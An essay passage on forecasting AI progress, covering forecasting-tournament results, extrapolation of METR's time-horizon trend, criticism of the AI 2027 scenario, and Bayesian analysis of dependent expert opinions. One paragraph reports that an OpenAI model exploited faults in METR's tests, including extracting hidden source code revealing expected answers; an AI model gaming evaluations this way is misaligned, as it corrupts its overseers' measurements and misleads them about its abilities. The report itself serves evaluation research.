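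Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of paid argument. One AI question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests of knowledge, coding and learning. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38% during the tournament, but that of the AI experts rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts gave a date, so one or two people changing their minds could account for the rise. Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement makes sense if participants were looking to confirm their existing beliefs, since no result that might embarrass them was due for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

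By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
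| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. Better language models raised all four results, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence about whom to trust than to four. Multiplying the ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

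The experts' greater optimism about technology also made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

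### Did base rates cause the misses?

Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The mix of questions complicates the case for extrapolating more. Many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those. Assuming no change would have done very poorly on the questions about AI exam results, so the overall scores don't show how well the trend rule did on AI alone.

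The history of MATH is more direct evidence. When the benchmark was published in March 2021, the best model tested solved 6.9% of the problems. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt then commissioned professional forecasters, who expected 12.7% by June 2022. A Google model reached 50.3% that month, just as the tournament was starting. Even at half that rate of improvement, the score would have passed 80% in another two years. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a cautious forecaster might have treated the jump as a one-off. But such a recent and public underestimate was a good reason for a wide range of forecasts that included much higher scores.

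The teams' written arguments suggest that they had noticed the trend and discounted it. According to Hadshar, those who expected AGI late warned against giving recent progress too much weight, and argued that current trends might not last and that the final steps could be the hardest. They also cited the poor record of past AI predictions, which is a base rate, though a flawed one. These arguments were about AGI, not exam scores, so they are only a hint that both causes played a part, with the base rate giving forecasters one reason to doubt the trend. On the olympiad question, by contrast, there was no series of AI scores to extend in 2022, and forecasters had little to go on except the lack of any precedent.

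Experts have made a similar mistake since. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts to predict the best score by any model in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had each solved one and together had solved three. The forecast was too low, but it is hard to say by how much from a difference of two or three problems.

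Before any of these misses, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, suggested that AI experts could use trends in game-playing and computer vision to forecast progress. It noted that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been impressively regular, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

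Sarma and colleagues find that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for further progress to show. A forecaster who wants to keep extrapolating then needs a new test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, deals with this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale based on how long they take a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original tasks, which ranged from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to machine-learning problems on which an expert can spend eight hours.

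METR has a model attempt each task several times and records how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the decline. In terms of odds, the curve for a task that takes a person time *t* is

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where *k* sets how steeply success falls with length and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length at which the odds are even. Suppose *h* is one hour and *k* is 1. The model then has odds of 2 to 1 on a half-hour task, a 67% chance, and odds of 1 to 2 on a two-hour task, a 33% chance. A horizon of one hour does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can be trusted with every task shorter than that.

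The trend comes from a second fit. METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out and plots the logarithm of *h* against release date. If horizons grow by a constant percentage, the points lie on a straight line:

log₂ h = a + (days since the start) / D

*D* is the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, and *D* depended heavily on where the trend line starts. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic from METR's fits, starting from the 320-minute horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025.

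| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 times | 1,600 hours |

With a forty-hour week, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about forty weeks, a more than twentyfold difference, even though all of them "continue the trend". Recent data are more relevant if something changed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. But there are fewer recent points to fit, and METR gives no margin of error for the 89-day doubling time. For the 131-day doubling time, it gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 23 and 113 times over two years.

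The choice of tasks also matters. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. This change in tasks alone more than doubles the two-year forecast. METR later corrected a modelling error, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but this effect is minor compared with that of the choice of starting year.

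In January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her public forecast allowed for some acceleration, with a median of 24 hours and an 80% chance of less than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. By the spring another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached at least 16 hours, three times the figure for Opus 4.5. At the 196-day trend, that increase would have taken ten months. So far the steeper trend lines have been more accurate, although METR has the least confidence in these measurements.

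### Running out of long tasks

Estimating a model's horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. Once it can do nearly every task in the set, the data show only that its horizon is long. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The uncertainty about one model at release was therefore as large as the change a forecaster might hope to predict over the following year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

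The scale is also least reliable for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

In June 2026, cheating made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. METR considered neither figure reliable.

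METR published results from harder tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress seems to be faster on work that a computer can check than on other work, so a single trend line may no longer be enough for forecasting.

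### Detailed stories

The failed forecasts discussed so far mostly expected too little of AI, but many others expected too much, and these usually came from people with a convincing account of how the technology would work. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He and Allen Newell had just built programs that searched for proofs much as they thought people did, and chess looked like a similar problem. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

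Chess is an unusually clean comparison because it also had a trend to extend. Chess programs play rated games, and their ratings rose fairly steadily for decades. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended that trend and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some teams in the 2022 tournament cited Kurzweil's failed predictions as a reason to expect AGI late. Many of his predictions have failed, but for chess he could compare the programs' ratings with those of the best human players on the same scale.

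Demonstrations of self-driving cars were a poor guide to when the cars would be widely available. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car. Its competitor Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so the technology did work in some places. But the demonstrations showed cars driving well on ordinary days, which was the easier part of the problem. They gave little indication of how long it would take to handle rare and dangerous situations, or to do so in every city.

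*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is far more careful. In it, a fictional American company has AI that can replace its best programmers by March 2027. AI then speeds up AI research, and superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in every field, arrives by the end of that year. The authors attached numbers to many of the steps. They first judged that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At a constant 65%, the automated programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2027. The authors both chose and graded the predictions, but if their grades are roughly right, the scenario has been too fast by a much smaller margin than Simon's or Musk's predictions.

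The model behind the dates has had a rougher reception. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of it. His main target was an assumption, used in a large share of the model's simulated futures, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, the time for all the doublings that could ever follow is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

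With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. As with Roodman's curve for world output, the explosion follows from the form of the curve. The starting point is nearly irrelevant, because a model with a horizon of one second would reach infinity on the same date as one with a horizon of one hour. titotal argued that such a strong assumption needed more justification, that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not show what their model produced. He added that several quite different curves fit so few points about equally well but diverge as soon as they extend beyond the data.

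In his reply, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted several of the errors, including the misleading graph, and the team revised the model and its description. He defended the claim that doublings should get faster, arguing that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. He added that an AI that surpasses people at projects of every length would have an infinite horizon by this measure, so the curve has to bend upwards before that point. He also said that people have to plan under uncertainty, and that ignoring a rough model means relying on some other, unexamined guess.

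Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. The 10% figure has to supply both, and titotal's criticism seems to hold on this point. In December 2025 the team released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. The size of that change, which came from rethinking the assumptions, is a better guide to the uncertainty than the range from any single version of the model.

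Newer evidence from inside the AI companies has not settled whether the *AI 2027* scenario is on track. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that both METR's trend and *AI 2027* greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He also finds that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicted.

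OpenAI's percentages support his point about the level. Putting them into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, when the best models had long since passed 16 hours on METR's own tasks. The evidence on growth is less clear. By this crude calculation, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's fits for the periods since 2019 and since 2023. The calculation assumes that the mix of work stayed the same, but it may have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as their agents improve.

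By contrast, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

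Naam and Mowshowitz could both be right, because Naam is looking at the length of task an agent can finish alone and Mowshowitz at how fast a whole company progresses when people and agents work together. The scenario tied the two closely, and it may turn out to be wrong about that link. If a company can double its speed with agents that still fail at most half-day tasks, task length is a poor guide to when AI research accelerates.

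### From test scores to social change

On this record, assuming little change has worked for rare events and slow-moving quantities but has failed on AI test scores. Extrapolating trends has worked best over a year or two, for things measured repeatedly on a scale with room left at the top. Even there, the choice of starting date can matter more than the choice of method. Detailed stories have sometimes described a real mechanism long before it showed up in any data, which neither of the other methods can do, but the dates they predicted have tended to be too early, by decades in the worst cases.

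These results don't transfer easily to forecasts of transformative AI, because a trend forecaster first has to decide which series to continue. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year for decades, and a forecaster who extends that trend will never predict a transformation, while one who extends METR's trend will find it hard to avoid predicting one. Choosing between them is the reference-class problem again, and accuracy on exam questions doesn't help with that choice.

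Participants in the 2022 tournament could give sensible answers about next year's test scores, but they did not have a stable opinion about economic transformation. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' medians had the same problem, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

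The tests also leave out much of what makes work difficult. In 2018 language models beat people on a test of reading comprehension and, as Second Thoughts points out, were still useless for most tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists limitations that METR had acknowledged: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin thinks the graph is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that fails at tidy tasks is unlikely to succeed at messy ones, so the graph at least helps to identify work that AI probably can't do yet. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* confirms that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic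 score.

Reliability adds a further gap, because a 50% chance of success is useful to a programmer who can check the result and try again, but not to a passenger in a driverless car. If *k* is 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. For many jobs, employers would want to know a model's 99% horizon, but METR does not report it because measuring it would take a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

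Forecasters also can't get around these problems by adopting the long-term views of whoever did best on the short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that every correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered.

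## When agreement among experts adds evidence

Forecasters who can't settle a question from past cases or trends often ask what informed people think, and they give an opinion more weight when many of those people share it. How much more weight it deserves depends on how the agreement came about. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three classmates, all about equally good at logic. Anna has marked a statement as false, while Beth and Chad have marked it as true. Since two of the three chose "true", the student should choose it too. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth without thinking, Chad's answer adds no evidence to hers, which leaves one independent answer on each side.

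### What a second opinion adds

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains this with likelihood ratios. Suppose Beth gets five out of six true-or-false questions right, whichever answer is correct. She is then five times as likely to write "true" when the statement is true as when it is false, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 5. It raises even odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. Chad's agreement multiplies those odds by a further factor:

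(chance that Chad agrees with Beth if she is right) / (chance that Chad agrees with Beth if she is wrong)

If Chad always copies Beth, both chances are 100% and the factor is 1. It is also 1 if both chances are 80%, or 40%. Chad's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right than when she is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is no more likely to agree when she is right a "non-discriminating reflector". In one of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, but copies her answer if he rolls anything else. Although Chad gets 72% of questions right, someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six.

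Goldman's examples of agreement that adds no evidence are a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that people pass on without checking. The disciples are as accurate as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. He would not want a layperson to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

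The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume experts' opinions are independent of each other. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. This seems right, so someone who treats the number of agreeing experts as evidence should have some reason to think their opinions are independent.

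Independence alone does not justify siding with the majority. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that the usual argument for majorities assumes that an expert's "yes" and "no" are equally trustworthy. Suppose three engineers independently inspect a bridge that has a 50% chance of having a crack. Each reports a crack 40% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. A report of a crack has a likelihood ratio of 8, while a report of no crack has a ratio of only 0.63. If one engineer reports a crack and two do not, the odds of a crack are 8 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 3 to 1, so the lone engineer is probably right.

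### Checking a source before relying on it

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argued that the principle that people whose opinions depend wholly on one another should count only once is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. He also defended, with qualifications, judging between views by how many experts hold them. Goldman's algebra is hard to fault, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. It is much less clear how many people who rely on others are as undiscriminating as the guru's disciples.

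The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on a source with care add evidence, because they consider whether the source is reliable, look out for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. If Chad checks Beth's working before copying her answer, his agreement is a reason to trust the answer more. Even if he checks only that Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. Lackey accepted that blind copying adds nothing, but she thought no special rule about dependence was needed to explain this, because someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, is irrational and therefore not Beth's equal as a judge of the question.

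Barnett replies that an opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty. The prediction must be made without using the person's actual conclusion, since otherwise every opinion would be predictable.

Careful copying can count as evidence under this test. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers but corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. He is certain to agree with her when she is right but has only a 50% chance of agreeing when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, or 91%. If he appears to check but never changes anything, his agreement adds no evidence because he would agree whether she was right or wrong.

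The test also separates Chad's opinion of Beth from the answer he writes down. If we don't know whether he judged her reliable, his matching answer suggests that he did, which is useful information. Once we know that he did, the matching answer adds no further information. His good opinion of her would be a reason to trust her even if he were ill on the day of the exam and never copied anything.

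Even people who reason correctly can add no evidence by agreeing with those before them. Coady discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose each person has a private hint that is right two times in three, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people both choose A, their choices give odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of A. The third person should then choose A even with a hint that points to B, because that hint gives odds of only 2 to 1 in favour of B. Everyone after that is in the same position, so an onlooker who sees a thousand people in a row choose A should be 71% confident in A, the same as after the first two. If the thousand people had published their hints instead of their choices, the answer would be practically certain.

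### Agreement without contact

Experts' opinions can also be dependent even if the experts have never heard of one another. In a deliberately unrealistic example, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. Dawn looks at how the chicken moves its head, and millions of other people look at how it struts. Everyone has equally good evidence for their own method and never misapplies it. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male.

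The chicken is as likely to be female as male, because the two methods are equally reliable and each is wrong equally often when they disagree. Without Dawn's judgment, the chance that the chicken was male would have been 90%, whether one person or a million had looked at its strut. The people who judged by strut may each have discovered the method alone, and they are all rational and accurate, so Lackey's explanation, blind copying, doesn't apply to them. Their opinions count as one because anyone who knew one opinion could have predicted the rest.

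In practice people do misapply methods, so a crowd has some use. A large majority's answer shows what the method gives when people use it properly. But the crowd's confidence should still stop at 90%, because people who use the same method can correct one another's mistakes in applying it but not the faults of the method itself.

A shared education can have a milder effect of the same kind. In another of Barnett's examples, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others badly, so the students tend to get the same questions right and wrong even though they never copy.

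### Conditional independence

Reliable experts will often agree even if they work independently, because each is usually right. If Beth and Chad work separately and each answers five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, they will both be right 25 times in 36 and both be wrong once in 36, so they will agree 72% of the time. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on about nine questions in ten. A high rate of agreement is therefore not a sign of copying, and it would be a mistake to want experts whose answers are unrelated.

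The kind of independence that matters is conditional independence: once the truth of the matter is fixed, one expert's opinion does not help to predict another's. In symbols, where B and C stand for Beth and Chad saying that *p* is true,

P(C | B and *p*) = P(C | *p*) and P(C | B and not-*p*) = P(C | not-*p*)

Shared mistakes are the best place to look for violations of independence. If Beth and Chad each get one question in six wrong, they would both be wrong on one in 36 when working independently, but on one in six if Chad copied Beth's answers.

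When two experts' opinions are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Beth and Chad each have a likelihood ratio of 5, so their agreement turns even odds into 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. The next table compares this case with other ways Chad might reach Beth's answer.

| How Chad answers | Odds that they are right when they agree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies Beth | 5 to 1 | 83% |
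| Copies half the time at random, otherwise works alone | 7.9 to 1 | 89% |
| Copies Beth but corrects half of her mistakes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Always works alone | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Never makes a mistake on the same question as Beth | Certain | 100% |

The last row shows a case that is better than independence. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six but have opposite weaknesses, so they are never both wrong. They disagree on a third of the questions, and whenever they agree, they are right. Nobody could be sure of this about real experts, but weaker versions seem fairly common. Agreement between an economist and an engineer who tend to make different kinds of mistake can be stronger evidence than agreement between two experts whose mistakes are unrelated.

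### One report, three readers

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date, and then reads a report arguing that it will. The forecaster judges that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability to 31%.

The forecaster then talks to three experts who have each read the report and are repeating its conclusion. If the forecaster treats them as three separate pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 to 9, or 64:9, and the probability is 88%. The correct figure is still 31%, because there is only one report. The mistake is easy to make when the experts don't mention, or have forgotten, where they got their opinion.

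People who have read the same document can still provide more evidence together than one of them would alone. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate Lackey's position with two experts who separately read a new book in their field and come to accept its claim. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion because each used their own expertise to judge the book. How much stronger depends on how likely each expert was to accept the book's argument if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. Barnett asks these two questions about anyone whom an argument has persuaded.

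Suppose each of the three experts would have accepted the report's conclusion 90% of the time if it was true and 60% of the time if it was false. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their judgements are otherwise independent, the odds become 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 9, or a probability of 60%. This is well above 31% but far below 88%. The probability would be lower if the report had a flaw that all three were likely to miss for the same reason, such as a technical assumption outside their field.

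### Are more independent groups more reliable?

These examples suggest a general rule that agreement is more trustworthy when experts think for themselves. Dellsén tried to prove this in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020). He defines experts as autonomous on a question to the extent that other experts' verdicts don't directly influence their own. They may still change their minds because of other people's evidence and arguments, as long as they judge these for themselves. For example, a doctor may base a second opinion only on the symptoms and test results, even if she privately gives the first doctor's diagnosis some weight. Forecasters call such an opinion an independent impression. Dellsén argues that autonomy benefits people outside the group who rely on the experts' consensus, but he doesn't claim that it makes any individual expert more accurate.

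He compares two groups of the same size whose members all accept a hypothesis *H*. He measures dependence by dividing the chance that everyone in a group accepts *H* by the product of the members' individual chances, so a ratio of 1 means that they are independent. He then makes two assumptions to keep the comparison fair. Each member of one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept *H*, and the two groups are equally likely to agree on *H* if it is true. By Bayes' theorem,

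P(*H* | all accept) = P(*H*) × P(all accept | *H*) / P(all accept)

Under the assumptions, the numerator is the same for both groups. The denominator is larger for the more dependent group because its members are more likely to agree overall. So *H* is less likely to be true when the more dependent group agrees on it than when the other group does.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but shows that the result depends entirely on assuming that dependent and independent experts are equally likely to agree on *H* when it is true. If dependent experts agree more often overall, this assumption means that all of their extra agreement is on falsehoods. It would be just as fair to assume that the two groups are equally likely to agree on *H* when it is false. All of the extra agreement would then be on truths, and the result would be reversed.

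As an example with pairs of experts, suppose *H* has a 50% chance of being true, and every expert accepts a true hypothesis 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time.

| Pair | Both accept *H* if true | Both accept *H* if false | Chance that *H* is true when both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly independent | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Dependent, with the same mistakes | 50% | 30% | 63% |
| Dependent, with the same insights | 70% | 10% | 88% |

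All six experts are equally good, and the two dependent pairs are equally dependent by Dellsén's measure. But when the experts in each pair agree, one dependent pair is less trustworthy than the independent pair and the other is more trustworthy.

Dellsén also gives a version of the proof with a weaker assumption, which allows the dependent group to agree on truths somewhat more often. This version covers the pair that shares mistakes and rules out the pair that shares insights, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Wright reports that Dellsén stressed in correspondence that his comparison applies only to groups that have already reached agreement. The last column of the table includes only such cases, and the order still reverses.

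The calculation for Beth and Chad is unaffected, because Chad was as likely to copy a wrong answer as a right one. Copying half the time makes them 3.5 times as likely to be wrong together but only 1.1 times as likely to be right together. Discussion, however, can help experts reach the truth. In Wright's example, Jill explains to Iris why a rival hypothesis fails, using facts that Iris knew but had not put together. The two then agree on a truth that neither could have established alone. Their opinions are less statistically independent as a result, though Iris still made up her own mind.

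Wright values autonomy for a different reason, which he calls critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis if its members examine it from a wider range of relevant viewpoints. When Iris accepts a claim just because Jill does, the group loses any objection that Iris could have found and Jill could not. The benefit therefore depends on the experts being different, because ten identical experts who each think for themselves only check the same evidence ten times.

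The same reasoning favours groups whose members have different backgrounds. To predict how a policy will affect unemployment, Wright would prefer a Federal Reserve macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist to three Federal Reserve macroeconomists. The three macroeconomists might be very good and entirely honest with one another, but they are likely to overlook the same things.

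This is a claim about how people reason, so it needs evidence that a proof can't supply, and Wright allows that other mechanisms may have the opposite effect. His conclusion is also weaker than the one Dellsén wanted. A group that rarely agrees will rarely agree on a falsehood, but that doesn't make its agreements reliable. They become more reliable only if the extra scrutiny reduces false agreement by a larger proportion than true agreement. That seems likely if the experts are competent, since a good critic should object to false claims more often than to true ones. But it is hard to say how large the difference is, or to rank two real groups by the range of their viewpoints.

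### When shared evidence does no harm

When mathematicians have all read the same proof of a theorem, their opinions are about as dependent as expert opinions can be, but this doesn't make the theorem less credible. Suppose a conjecture starts with a 10% chance of being true, and a published proof that others have checked line by line has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The probability rises to 99.9%. Mistakenly counting three readers as three proofs would raise it further, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With the report on AGI, the same mistake raised the probability from 31% to 88%. Counting evidence more than once causes the largest errors when the evidence is informative but far from decisive.

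Shared evidence is also harmless when it comes from good measurement. Astronomers who all use the same accurate table of planetary positions will make the same correct predictions. Sharing a source is risky because everyone who relies on it repeats its errors, so it matters less when there is good reason to think the errors are few.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. Mathematicians who accepted the result on Kempe's word added nothing to the case for it, unlike those who went through the steps and so might have found the mistake. Arguments about when AGI will arrive are much harder to check this way because they depend on judgements about which past cases are relevant and how long trends will last. A careful reader can follow every step of such an argument and still be unable to tell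 whether its starting assumptions are correct.

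## How much a group of dependent experts is worth

Ten experts who share some of their sources are worth more than one expert and less than ten independent ones. When their forecasts are numbers, such as the year an AI milestone will arrive, a short formula gives the number of independent experts they are worth. The formula uses the error correlation, ρ, which measures how much forecasters miss in the same direction on the same questions. For numerical forecasts, a ρ of 0 roughly corresponds to conditional independence. If ρ is 1, all of the experts' errors rise and fall together.

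### Deriving the effective number

Suppose *n* experts forecast the same quantities. Each expert's errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of experts has correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast is the sum of their errors divided by *n*. Squaring that sum gives *n* terms for the experts' own errors, which average σ² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of experts, which average ρσ² each. So

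variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, ten experts count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent experts, and a hundred count as 100/30.7, or 3.3. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ from below, so no number of such experts counts as more than about 3.3.

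| Error correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The effective number of experts should also replace the actual number when likelihood ratios are multiplied. Suppose ten experts give the same forecast, one such forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the experts were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With an error correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 2.7, so they multiply the odds by only 1.5²·⁷, or about 3.

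Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out these limits for expert opinion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Leslie Kish had used the same formula in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

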